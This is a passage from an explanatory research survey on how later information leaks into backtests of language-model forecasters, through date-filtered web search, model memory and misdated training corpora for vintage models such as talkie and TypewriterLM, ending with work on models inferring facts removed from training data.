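| Questions with a page rated 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The percentages for questions depend on how many pages someone reads. If three of 100 pages reveal the answer, a forecaster that reads ten of the 100 at random has about a 27% chance of reading at least one of the three. A forecaster that picks the pages that look most relevant would probably have a higher chance.

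The 41.0% and 54.8% are also less certain than they look because they depend on the model that judged the pages. Two people rated 134 of the pages, and the model's rating matched theirs 76.1% of the time, with ratings of 0 and 1 counted as the same. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. But if the model wrongly gave a 4 to just one clean page in 200, about 39% of questions would have such a page by chance, and 134 pages are too few to rule out an error rate that low.

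To measure how the leaks affected forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page rated 4. The forecaster was gpt-oss-120b again. The questions opened after its knowledge cutoff, so its weights should not have contained the answers.

| Pages in the context | Average number | Mean Brier score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
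| Rated 0 | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Rated 2–4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Rated 3–4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Rated 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With clean pages, the model did about as well as someone who always answers 50%. An average of fewer than five leaking pages cut its mean score by more than half. The model did slightly worse with only pages rated 4 than with pages rated 3 and 4 together. The researchers attribute this to corroboration, saying that more evidence made the model less likely to be misled by one snippet it had misread.

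Using one model as both judge and forecaster weakens this result, as El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge, because the model may misread a page the same way in both roles. The judge also had the correct answer in its prompt, so it could have mistaken some old pages for leaks because they pointed towards that answer. The forecaster would then have received a selection of pages that happened to be right. Every question had at least one page rated 4, so the drop from 0.242 to 0.108 is larger than a leaky search would cause across an ordinary set of questions.

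### How later information gets into old pages

A date filter can let through a page that was published before the cutoff but updated afterwards. For a question that opened on 11 November 2021, about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google's filter let through a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017. By the time of the study, much of the database's text had been added after the cutoff, including launches up to 2023.

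**Related-article boxes.** For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article that seemed unchanged, but the website displayed a box of related articles next to it, including one about a North Korean launch in December 2023. Websites fill such boxes automatically, so current headlines can appear beside any old article.

Search results can also reveal an outcome by what they omit. Another question, from October 2021, asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war. Because the timeline continues past 2024 and a thorough one would have included a war, a reader can infer that there wasn't one. El Lahib and colleagues never rated an absence higher than 3, since even a thorough source can leave something out.

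A page can contain information from after its stated date. A question from November 2021 asked whether another country would join NATO before 2024. One page had a last-updated date of 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A researcher who checked the search results by their stated dates would have accepted this page. Paleka and colleagues found a similar case in a search for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. A result dated 14 January 2024 highlighted the prize.

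Web pages accumulate more information from after the cutoff date as time passes. On Google, 46.3% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 26.6% for questions from 2025. A backtest set further in the past is therefore more likely to retrieve later information, at least when it relies on today's web.

### Leaks without any late text

Even if a researcher removed every sentence added after the cutoff, the order of the search results could still reveal information about later events, because today's search engine learned from data about them. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. An article about how the Electoral College works appeared near the top, although the date was not strongly connected with US politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently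 featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

These examples suggest a bias, but nobody outside Google can easily check what the results would have been in 2018. Paleka and colleagues present the bias as a strong hypothesis.

Even a modest bias would carry information. Imagine that one of eight firms later collapses, and each is equally likely to be the one. Identifying it takes 3 bits. Suppose the search engine puts an old article about the doomed firm first half the time, and otherwise one of the other seven at random. After seeing which firm comes first, the forecaster has this much uncertainty left:

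(1/2) × log₂ 2 + (1/2) × log₂ 14 ≈ 2.40 bits

The order of the results has supplied 0.60 bits, though every article is genuinely old.

The choice of questions can also leak answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a researcher uses this question in a backtest in 2025, a model that knows the real date can infer that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been settled until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions that would have been settled by the time of the backtest, whatever the answer.

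Questions written from news reports after the event are flawed in a different way because they can give away their answers. One data set includes a question about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would think to ask unless it had happened. The data set also includes altered questions with the opposite answer to compensate, but even weak classifiers got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

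### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A backtest can also fail because the model learned the outcome in training. Researchers can use only events after the model's knowledge cutoff, with a margin in case the effective cutoff is later, but that excludes most of history. The easiest alternative is to instruct the model to ignore anything it learned about events after the simulated date.

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions on models from 2024. In one task, the model had to assume the date was, say, 1 September 2022 and predict Meta's share price a year later. The researchers used only prices the model could recall when asked directly. They counted a prediction as a leak if it differed from the true price by less than 3% of the starting price.

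| Model | Given only the date | Told not to use later information | Asked to check its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 43.9% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2% | 5.9% | 6.6% |

The instruction seems to have worked well for two of the models. An honest forecaster would also come within 3% of the actual price about 8% of the time, if the year's price changes have a standard deviation of 30% around its forecast, which is common for a single company. The lowest rates in the table could therefore be due to luck alone.

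GPT-4o may have avoided the right price partly by making worse predictions. The average gap between its predictions and those of human analysts grew from about $72 to $491 with the instruction. A wild prediction made to avoid a remembered price doesn't show what the model would have predicted without the memory.

GPT-4o found it harder to ignore the dates of accidents and other unpredictable events. When told that it was a week before the event, it gave the exact date in 67.3% of cases without the instruction and 38.0% with it. When told that it was a year before, it did so in 12.1% and 3.5% of cases, respectively.

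Newer models still have this problem. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave Qwen3.5-35B, a 2026 model, a date limit in its prompt and asked it to rank companies by their share returns. The model still based 12.7% of its claims on information from after that date.

### Checking claims and training for compliance

Instead of trusting a model to obey, researchers can check its reasoning. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, propose a system called TimeSPEC that works as follows:

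1. A model searches the web with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A supervising model splits the reasons into single claims and establishes when each became public, searching the web where necessary.
3. If any claim is too late, the system searches again with different queries, writes a new draft and checks that too.
4. The system makes the final forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

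A late claim matters more if the forecast depends on it, so the researchers weight claims by their influence. They remove and restore claims in different combinations, and average how much each one changes the prediction. This average is the claim's Shapley value, φ. With ℓ equal to 1 for a late claim and 0 for any other, the leakage rate is:

Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

If a forecast rests on two claims with values of 0.3 and 0.1, and only the more influential one is late, the rate is 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

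To isolate leakage from search, one of their comparisons used 827 questions that were settled after the knowledge cutoffs of all three models tested, so the answers couldn't have been in their training data. The leakage rate was at most 0.6% without search and between 16.7% and 18.5% with date-filtered search. This supports El Lahib and colleagues' main finding with different questions and a different measure.

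TimeSPEC reduced the rate on those questions to 2.7–4.2%. On 1,942 older questions, where memory could also leak, it reduced the rate from 4.7–13.1% to 0.8–1.8%. Accuracy, measured as 1 minus the Brier score, fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

A forecast can benefit from hindsight even if every claim passes the date check, because a model that has already seen the outcome can choose old evidence that points to that outcome and leave out old evidence that doesn't.

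TEMPO trains the model itself to avoid late claims, which use information from after the cutoff date. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program counts the late claims in each. If any answer in the group has one, the reward for an answer with n late claims is e^(−0.5n), which is 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. The training rewards accuracy only if none of the answers has any, so a better prediction can't make up for a late claim.

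After this training, late claims made up 0.6–3.7% of the total across three tasks and two Qwen models, compared with 2.1–12.7% for the untrained models with a date limit in the prompt. TimeSPEC had lower rates in five of the six comparisons, but it requires web searches and several extra steps for every forecast. TEMPO requires neither after training, but it does require a model with open weights and training questions with suitable dates.

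Here too, the program can count only the claims that the model writes down. The share-price task covered the six months from December 2019, when the pandemic began. The trained models scored about 0.63 on a scale where random rankings average 0.5. The untrained models, with a date limit in the prompt, scored about 0.49 on questions from 2026 whose answers they could not have known. Zhang and Stadie interpret the difference as genuine prediction from older evidence, but it could equally come from memorized information about the pandemic that affects the rankings without appearing in the models' written reasons.

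### Correcting the score afterwards

Researchers can also accept that a model remembers some outcomes and estimate how much this improved its score. A common check compares the model's accuracy on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), four of five leading models failed this check because they did better on earlier questions, even though all the questions were settled after their cutoffs and they had no outcomes to remember. A model has more relevant background for events soon after its training ends, so its accuracy can fall on later events without any leak.

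The correction uses a second model that was not trained on the outcomes but has a similar decline in background knowledge. Suppose the model under test has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, a difference of 0.05. The comparison model scores 0.19 and 0.21 on the same questions, a difference of 0.02. The remaining 0.03 is the estimated effect of memory, so the corrected score for the earlier questions is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18.

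A partial memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. Suppose a forecast made without that memory would give 40% to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.09.

To test their method, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same articles, but removed the outcomes from one copy's set. Seeing 64 articles that gave the outcome improved the Brier score by 0.063, and a single article improved it by about 0.01. The method detected this planted leak at the right date. Among leading commercial models, it found one clear sign of memory, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. That estimate compares GPT-5.5 with older GPT-5 models, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller jump that was not statistically significant.

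The correction doesn't work for leaks through search. It assumes that questions from after the model's cutoff are free of leaks, which is true of a frozen model without retrieval. But a search engine can return the answer to any settled question, regardless of when the model was trained.

### Screening pages and freezing the web

Many researchers keep using live search and add further checks. *LEAP* (2026) reports an audit that compared each page's timestamp with the cutoff and looked for wording that suggested hindsight. It found no violations, but the NATO page shows that a timestamp check can pass a page it should reject. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds other safeguards to the date filter because old pages may have changed, and blocks prediction-market pages that could reveal the outcome.

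Another model can read each page and decide whether it is safe. Wang and colleagues criticise the filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) because it has access to the question and the correct answer. In one case, it removed a forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement, apparently because the forecast was right, so the outcome affected what the forecaster could read.

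Their own reviewer is given only the page. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, including those whose timing was unclear. The researchers had 3,087 pages reviewed again with more reasoning, and the second review found information from after the cutoff date in 14 that had passed. If that share holds for all the pages, the reviewer let through about 1,400 pages with such information, across roughly 2,300 attempts at a question.

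Removing a page can also make a forecaster look better in a backtest than it would have at the time. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have been wrong before its update. A forecaster in the backtest never sees the mistaken version that a forecaster at the time would have read.

A frozen snapshot avoids page updates. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) provides tens of thousands of saved web pages for each of several hundred questions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 and about 10,100 pages for each. The best single-model agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131. FutureSearch, the company behind the series, has since released a third edition with 2,386 questions.

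A page saved in 2025 can't contain a 2026 headline, but using a snapshot doesn't remove later knowledge from a model's weights. Claude Opus 4.7, whose knowledge cutoff is January 2026, appeared to use later knowledge on the October questions, so Liptay and colleagues left models with such late cutoffs out of their main comparison.

The ranking of results may also leak information from after the cutoff date. RetroSearch, the search tool for these snapshots, sends the query to today's Google and then drops every result that isn't in the saved collection, so the old pages that remain are in the order Google ranks them now. According to El Lahib and colleagues, RetroSearch's developers acknowledge this possible bias.

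Wang and colleagues instead rank their archive of about 20 million news pages with a formula based on word counts, using only text from before the cutoff. What became important later can't affect this ranking, but it may miss relevant articles that use different words. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses a language model from 2025 to match queries with articles by meaning, which rules out bias from events in 2026. But it dates each article by the publisher's metadata where it can, and by the time of capture only otherwise. The time of capture is safer, because a saved page can't contain anything added after it was saved.

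RetroSearch needs a connection to Google, but a fixed archive with its own ranking could run entirely on an isolated server. The planning office could use such an archive to test whether its chatbot would have predicted the results of past permit appeals. The archive would have to contain copies saved before each decision, since a case file from today's shared drive might be dated before the decision but still include the result.

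## Models trained only on old text

No commercial model can genuinely forecast the 1930s, even from a clean archive of old pages, because all of them learned about the Second World War in training. Some researchers have therefore trained new models only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls these vintage language models, a phrase it credits to Owain Evans. Information reaches such a model mainly through its training data, and any text there from after the cutoff is a leak.

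### talkie and TypewriterLM

Levine and colleagues released talkie in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff just before the First World War. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of them come from scanned books in Harvard's library, and most of the rest come from the British Library, Parliament, the Royal Society and London's central criminal court.

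Many smaller projects have trained models on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and surveys earlier work, including Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The paper also describes TiMaGPT, twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, whose makers reconstructed old revisions of Wikipedia articles to keep out later edits. Constantin (2026) built a model with a cutoff of 1900 for about $80 and warns in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* that limiting text to a specific year is "error prone".

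Levine and colleagues also planned to release a much larger talkie, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In mid-September, their announcement still said they hoped to release it "this summer".

talkie's answers can be convincingly old-fashioned. Asked about the world in 2026, it described steamships that cross from London to New York in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. It has no system prompt to give it a date. Duvenaud, quoted in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable*, thinks it is not yet capable of working out its own cutoff.

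### How later text gets into an old corpus

To build a vintage corpus, researchers keep each text whose recorded date is no later than the cutoff. This fails when the recorded date is wrong, or when it is correct for only part of the text.

Journals caused the best-documented failure. The Harvard collection's main date is the year of printing for an ordinary book, but for a journal or other series it may be the year the series began, so every later volume can pass the date filter. The planning office might have the same problem with a binder labelled 1987 that has last month's council minutes at the back.

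An early version of TypewriterLM correctly dated the Civil Rights Act to 1964, 51 years after the model's cutoff, and wrote that the law had abolished segregation and removed barriers to social services and educational facilities. Luo and colleagues found a likely source, a passage in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The passage also mentions the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and a fair-housing law, presumably the one from 1968, so the volume probably dates from at least 55 years after the cutoff. The second version doesn't reproduce the answer exactly.

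TypewriterLM also gave 27 November 1918 as the date Czechoslovakia became a republic. The likely source this time was a passage in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. But the passage has 18 October, so the model may have also learned about the republic from another text, or got the day wrong. The researchers call both passages potential sources. They have found no source for a third answer, which dated the International Labour Organization to 1919.

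Old books can also contain new text. The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has an updated preface. If the catalogue lists that edition under 1925, the preface ends up in the training data, as do any footnotes an editor added later.

To catch such texts, Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's corpus with a classifier that looked for anachronistic sequences of words. It judged whole documents, so one modern footnote in a long book could probably get past it. Some later text certainly did. Asked who was president in 1936 and which laws he had signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three measures:

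- the National Recovery Act of 1933
- the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1935
- the Emergency Banking Act of 1935

The last two are really from 1933. A model with a 1930 cutoff might have guessed Roosevelt, who was then governor of New York, but it could hardly have guessed the names of the laws. The announcement attributes this answer to the 13-billion-weight model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion-weight version in another. It adds that the larger model had some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues blame imperfect filtering but don't identify the texts responsible. Willison noted in April that they had not released the training data, which outsiders would need to search for those texts.

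Library stamps also leak information from after the period, but less of it. Harvard's scans contain ownership marks, catalogue numbers and notes about donors, which Luo and colleagues removed along with web addresses and publishers' details. An earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". The phrase implies that somebody processed the text after Google was founded in 1998, although it doesn't describe any event.

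Even the list of word fragments that a model uses can carry information. Software usually builds this list by finding common sequences of letters in a large amount of text, so a list made from web pages would probably include "internet" as a single fragment. Luo and colleagues built their list from the historical corpus instead.

### Modern facts added by text recognition

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software has to convert images of printed pages into text. Conventional text recognition makes many mistakes with old print. In the sample of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* that Levine and colleagues reproduce, "Emerald City" became "Emerald Cit4".

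Errors from optical character recognition (OCR) make training much less efficient. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on text from conventional OCR reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning of the OCR text raised this to 70%.

Newer text-recognition software uses AI models that process both images and language. It is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts, probably because the models were trained on modern text and fill in illegible words with whatever that training makes probable. Checking the book's date wouldn't catch these insertions, because the date is correct. The researchers are developing their own recognition system for historical print.

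### Post-training as a channel

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and is poor at answering questions. Developers usually fix this by fine-tuning it on example conversations written by people or newer models. For a model trained only on old text, these examples are another way for newer information to get in, even if the original corpus contains none.

Levine and colleagues tuned talkie in three stages:

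1. They turned old reference works, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, into pairs of requests and answers, and trained talkie on them.
2. They had talkie answer newly generated requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and training made the preferred ones more likely. Its average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie, kept the better ones and trained talkie on those.

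A choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit, so one verdict from the judge can't convey much about the modern world, but thousands of verdicts that favour the same habits can teach a style. After this stage, the 7-billion-weight talkie wrote in "listicles", the numbered lists typical of web articles. In the third stage, Claude's messages could also introduce modern words and facts directly. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and they hope to use vintage models as judges later.

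Another approach is to filter modern examples by date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did this for ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. They had GPT-4.1 check each example for anything that became known or important after 1999. They told it to reject doubtful cases, and kept only the examples it approved with the maximum confidence of 10. About 425,000 examples passed.

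What a filter removes depends on how its instructions are worded. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-nano to keep only "timeless" examples and defined time-sensitive facts as those that could become outdated. The instructions classify a statement about React 18, a software library, as timeless because it is a historical fact that will not change. But React 18 came out in 2022, so the statement would leak later information into any model with an earlier cutoff.

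Even a perfect filter for facts would not remove the examples' modern style. GPT-3 generated about 67,000 of the examples that He and colleagues used. Luo and colleagues argue that this style is a leak too, because vocabulary and phrasing also carry information about when a text was written.

### Answers limited to the words of a source

Luo and colleagues' solution is lexical grounding, which allows an answer in the fine-tuning data to use only words from a historical passage. Let p be the passage, V(p) the set of words in it, and A a short list of grammatical words such as "the", "this" and "thou". A program accepts an answer only if every word in it belongs to:

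V(p) ∪ A

Any number in the answer must also be in the passage. The program allows for small differences in word endings and small scanning errors, such as a word split across two pages.

Suppose an old handbook contains the sentence "The telegraph conveys messages along a wire by means of an electric current." The answer "The telegraph conveys messages by an electric current" would pass, but "The telegraph sends messages electronically" would fail because "sends" and "electronically" are not in the passage.

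The researchers made two sets of examples this way. For the smaller set, they kept the 1,000 best pairs, after Claude Opus had written the questions and human reviewers had checked them for later knowledge. They also added 30 longer dialogues, half of which are based on parliamentary debates from 1853 to 1864 and use the original speeches word for word as replies. For the larger set, they trained TypewriterLM itself on the 1,000 pairs from the smaller set to write a question for a given answer, which produced 287,860 usable pairs.

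This greatly reduces the influence of modern language, but some remains because Claude wrote questions for the smaller set and an AI judge helped select examples for both sets. The rule restricts which words an answer may contain but not how they are combined, so an answer could make a claim its passage doesn't.

Lexical grounding also depends on correct dates. If the passage came from the misfiled *House Journal*, V(p) would include "Civil", "Rights" and "1964", and the program would accept an answer about the Civil Rights Act.

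### The cost in ability

Vintage models are much weaker than modern ones, partly because there is so little old text. To measure the difference, Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computing as talkie, but on modern web pages. The modern model did better on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy.

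talkie could solve a few programming problems when given examples in its context. All its correct solutions were single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, the context included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. (Levine and colleagues also want to know whether a vintage model could rediscover later science, such as general relativity.)

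Luo and colleagues compared several models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed HellaSwag scenes that required modern knowledge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of the remaining scenes in older prose. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Model | Training text up to | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag, modern topics removed | HellaSwag, older prose |
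|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 50.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Testing in older prose lowered the modern models' scores by 7 to 12 points and raised those of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM by about 4 points. So part of vintage models' apparent weakness comes from testing them in modern English. Still, talkie, with 13 billion weights, did only slightly better on ARC-Easy than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion.

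Lexical grounding doesn't seem to have made TypewriterLM much worse at following instructions. A modern judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-1900, a model tuned on unrestricted modern text, in 42.0% or 46.5% of comparisons, depending on the set of examples. But TypewriterLM should have had an advantage, because it has more than twice as many weights as GPT-1900.

The ChronoGPT results suggest that a shortage of text matters more than an early cutoff. The version with a 1999 cutoff won 12.6% of comparisons against a modern chat model of similar size, and the version with a 2024 cutoff won only 16.8%. The modern model had trained on about 31 times as much text.

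A weak model can still be useful for a backtest. He and colleagues had ChronoGPT-Instruct classify headlines from 2007 to 2023 as good or bad news for a company, always using a version from before the year in question. They then simulated buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its variability, was 0.95. Two modern models reached 1.53 and 1.76. The researchers conclude that at least 54–62% of the modern models' apparent success (0.95/1.76 and 0.95/1.53) doesn't depend on later information. The rest could be due to leaks of later information or to better language skills.

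### Measuring surprise

One way to look for leaks is to measure the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events. It should assign lower probabilities to events from after its cutoff, unless its training data describes those events.

For each fragment of the description, the model gives a probability p, and −ln p measures the surprise. The sum over all the fragments is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing by the length of the text in bytes (roughly one per letter) makes long and short descriptions comparable:

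bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

For an 80-byte description with an NLL of 66.5, the result is 66.5 / (0.693 × 80), or about 1.20 bits per byte.

Levine and colleagues measured how surprising almost 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues built a similar test, HISTORY-EVENT, from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 in Wikipedia's timelines. Average surprise rose from 1.14 bits per byte before the model's cutoff to 1.61 after it for talkie's base model, and from 1.24 to 1.60 for TypewriterLM. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no such rise across the decades.

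These results are good evidence that the vintage models lack most later information, but an average can't rule out isolated leaks. Suppose TypewriterLM had memorised ten of the 1,168 later events in the recall test below, and this lowered its surprise at each from 1.6 to 0.8. The average for all 1,168 would fall by 10 × 0.8 / 1,168, or less than 0.01.

### Measuring recall

Luo and colleagues also looked for individual leaks by questioning the models. They described each event without its year and asked the model to explain it and give the year. They used the 1,744 events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could explain and date correctly, then used the same Gemini model to grade the vintage models' answers.

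An answer passed the strict standard if it gave the correct year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard required only the extra information. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff counts as recall, and one about a later event counts as a leak.

| Model | Recall, strict | Recall, relaxed | Leaks, strict | Leaks, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
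| talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller tuning set | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No model leaked more than 0.1% of later events by the strict standard or 0.9% by the relaxed one. TimeCapsuleLLM, whose training text ends in 1875, leaked none, but it also produced almost nothing correct about earlier events, so it would probably have passed even with plenty of later text in its corpus.

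talkie's base model has a milder form of the same problem. Let f be the share of later events on which its corpus contains leaked text, and r the chance that it recalls an event it has read about. The test will then find leaks for about f × r of the later events. Recall of earlier events suggests that r is about 2.9%. If leaked text covered one later event in ten, the expected result would be:

0.10 × 0.029 = 0.0029

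That is three of the 1,025 later events in the test, and the model would get none of them right by chance about 5% of the time. So its strict score of zero is compatible with leaked text on about 100 of the later events.

The chat version's zero is better evidence because its r is 34.5%. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about nine events, but it assumes that the training text covers leaked events as well as earlier ones. A few misfiled volumes would mention most later events only briefly, so r would be lower for those events and the true limit higher.

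The test also missed known leaks. Levine and colleagues had reported that talkie had information about Roosevelt's laws and the United Nations. In an earlier run by Luo and colleagues, the chat version correctly dated the New Deal to 1933, but in the published run it had no strict leaks.

talkie's relaxed leaks rose from about three events to nine after tuning. Claude could have introduced some of the information, but tuning also made talkie far better at recalling events from before 1931, so it may only have made existing leaks easier to find. The numbers are too small to tell.

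A model may have information about an event even when its answer suggests otherwise. According to The Decoder, the model talkie answered that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", although its makers had found details related to the Second World War in its answers to other questions.

The leak test by He and colleagues has the opposite weakness: it covers only six elections and six events, so it could easily miss a leak about anything else. Their models had to complete a list of US presidents and sentences about major events, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Across all the yearly versions, the models got 67 of 83 answers about presidents and 76 of 80 about events right when the answer predated the cutoff, and none right when it came later. Because recall was so high before the cutoff, the lack of correct answers after it is stronger evidence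 against a leak than it would be if recall were low.

Luo and colleagues think later social values could also leak into a model, but neither test measures whether this has happened. To test for this, researchers would have to decide which opinions nobody could have held in 1913.

### "Contamination-free by construction"

Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as "contamination-free by construction", meaning that the models cannot have seen a test's questions in training. The same announcement reports talkie's leaks. The claim is false for historical events, but it is reasonable for the programming test they discuss, because nobody wrote Python before the 1990s and a misfiled volume of the *House Journal* is unlikely to contain Python exercises.

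He and colleagues give a more formal version of the argument. For a cutoff τ, they define the training set as every text σ that satisfies:

date(σ) ≤ τ

If the dates are right, no text from after the cutoff date τ can enter the training data. But a computer can compare τ only with the recorded date, which for the *House Journal* was 1789. He and colleagues acknowledge that scanning errors can produce wrong dates and that GPT-4.1 may have misjudged some examples. Their claim of "perfect temporal separation" therefore describes the design but may not hold for the finished models.

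Larger models will probably make any remaining leaks more visible. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites earlier work in which memorisation grew with the number of copies of a text in the training data. It also grew log-linearly with model size, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same amount. A small model may therefore pass a leak test that a larger one trained on the same corpus would fail. Levine and colleagues expect the larger talkie's corpus to grow to more than a trillion tokens, so it will need better filters, which they are developing.

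## Facts removed from training data and how they return

A date filter is meant to remove everything after a certain day from the training data. Sometimes a developer wants to remove something much narrower, such as a single address or one area of biology.

Suppose the county deletes the address of a women's refuge from old permit files before fine-tuning the planning office's model on them. The files still contain a neighbour's complaint about the refuge's security lights, a remark that the refuge is ten minutes' walk from the bus station, and permission for an unusually high fence. None of these gives the address, but someone who read them all could probably find the building. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model can make this kind of inference during training.

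### Naming a city from distances

The researchers gave code names to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Paris, for example, was "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and compass directions between the coded cities and other places. One example gave the distance from Santiago to City 50337 as 11,800 kilometres. The researchers told the model in the instructions that each code stood for a real city, but did not identify the cities in any example.

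Each coded city had 5,045 examples comparing it with the other coded cities and with 500 known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The minimum distance prevented the model from simply picking somewhere near the closest known city. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest 100 kilometres.

One such distance is a weak clue. If the true figure could be up to 250 kilometres higher or lower, City 50337 lies in a ring around Santiago that covers about 19 million of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. That provides log₂ (510/19), or about 4.7, bits of information about its location. A ring around a second city usually crosses the first ring in two places, and a third distance usually shows which of them contains City 50337.

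The model may not have calculated any rings. GPT-3.5 already had information about where Paris is, and treating City 50337 as Paris would have improved all its predictions about that code at once.

After training the models, the researchers asked them which city each code stood for, without giving them any of the distances in the context or letting them reason in writing first. On average, ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time. For comparison, the researchers calculated how often the models gave each name regardless of which code the question was about. That baseline can't average more than 20%, because the five names' probabilities add up to at most 100%.

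The models could also use what they had inferred. For example, they had to pick a common food in City 50337 from five dishes, four of them from countries near France. Across the cities, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. Fine-tuned copies of GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5 did no better than the baselines when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its context instead. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had identified the cities during training, not while answering. GPT-4o did better with examples in context, but still worse than the fine-tuned models. A model allowed to reason in writing might have done much better, since it could have compared the distances step by step.

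### Weak clues and obscure answers

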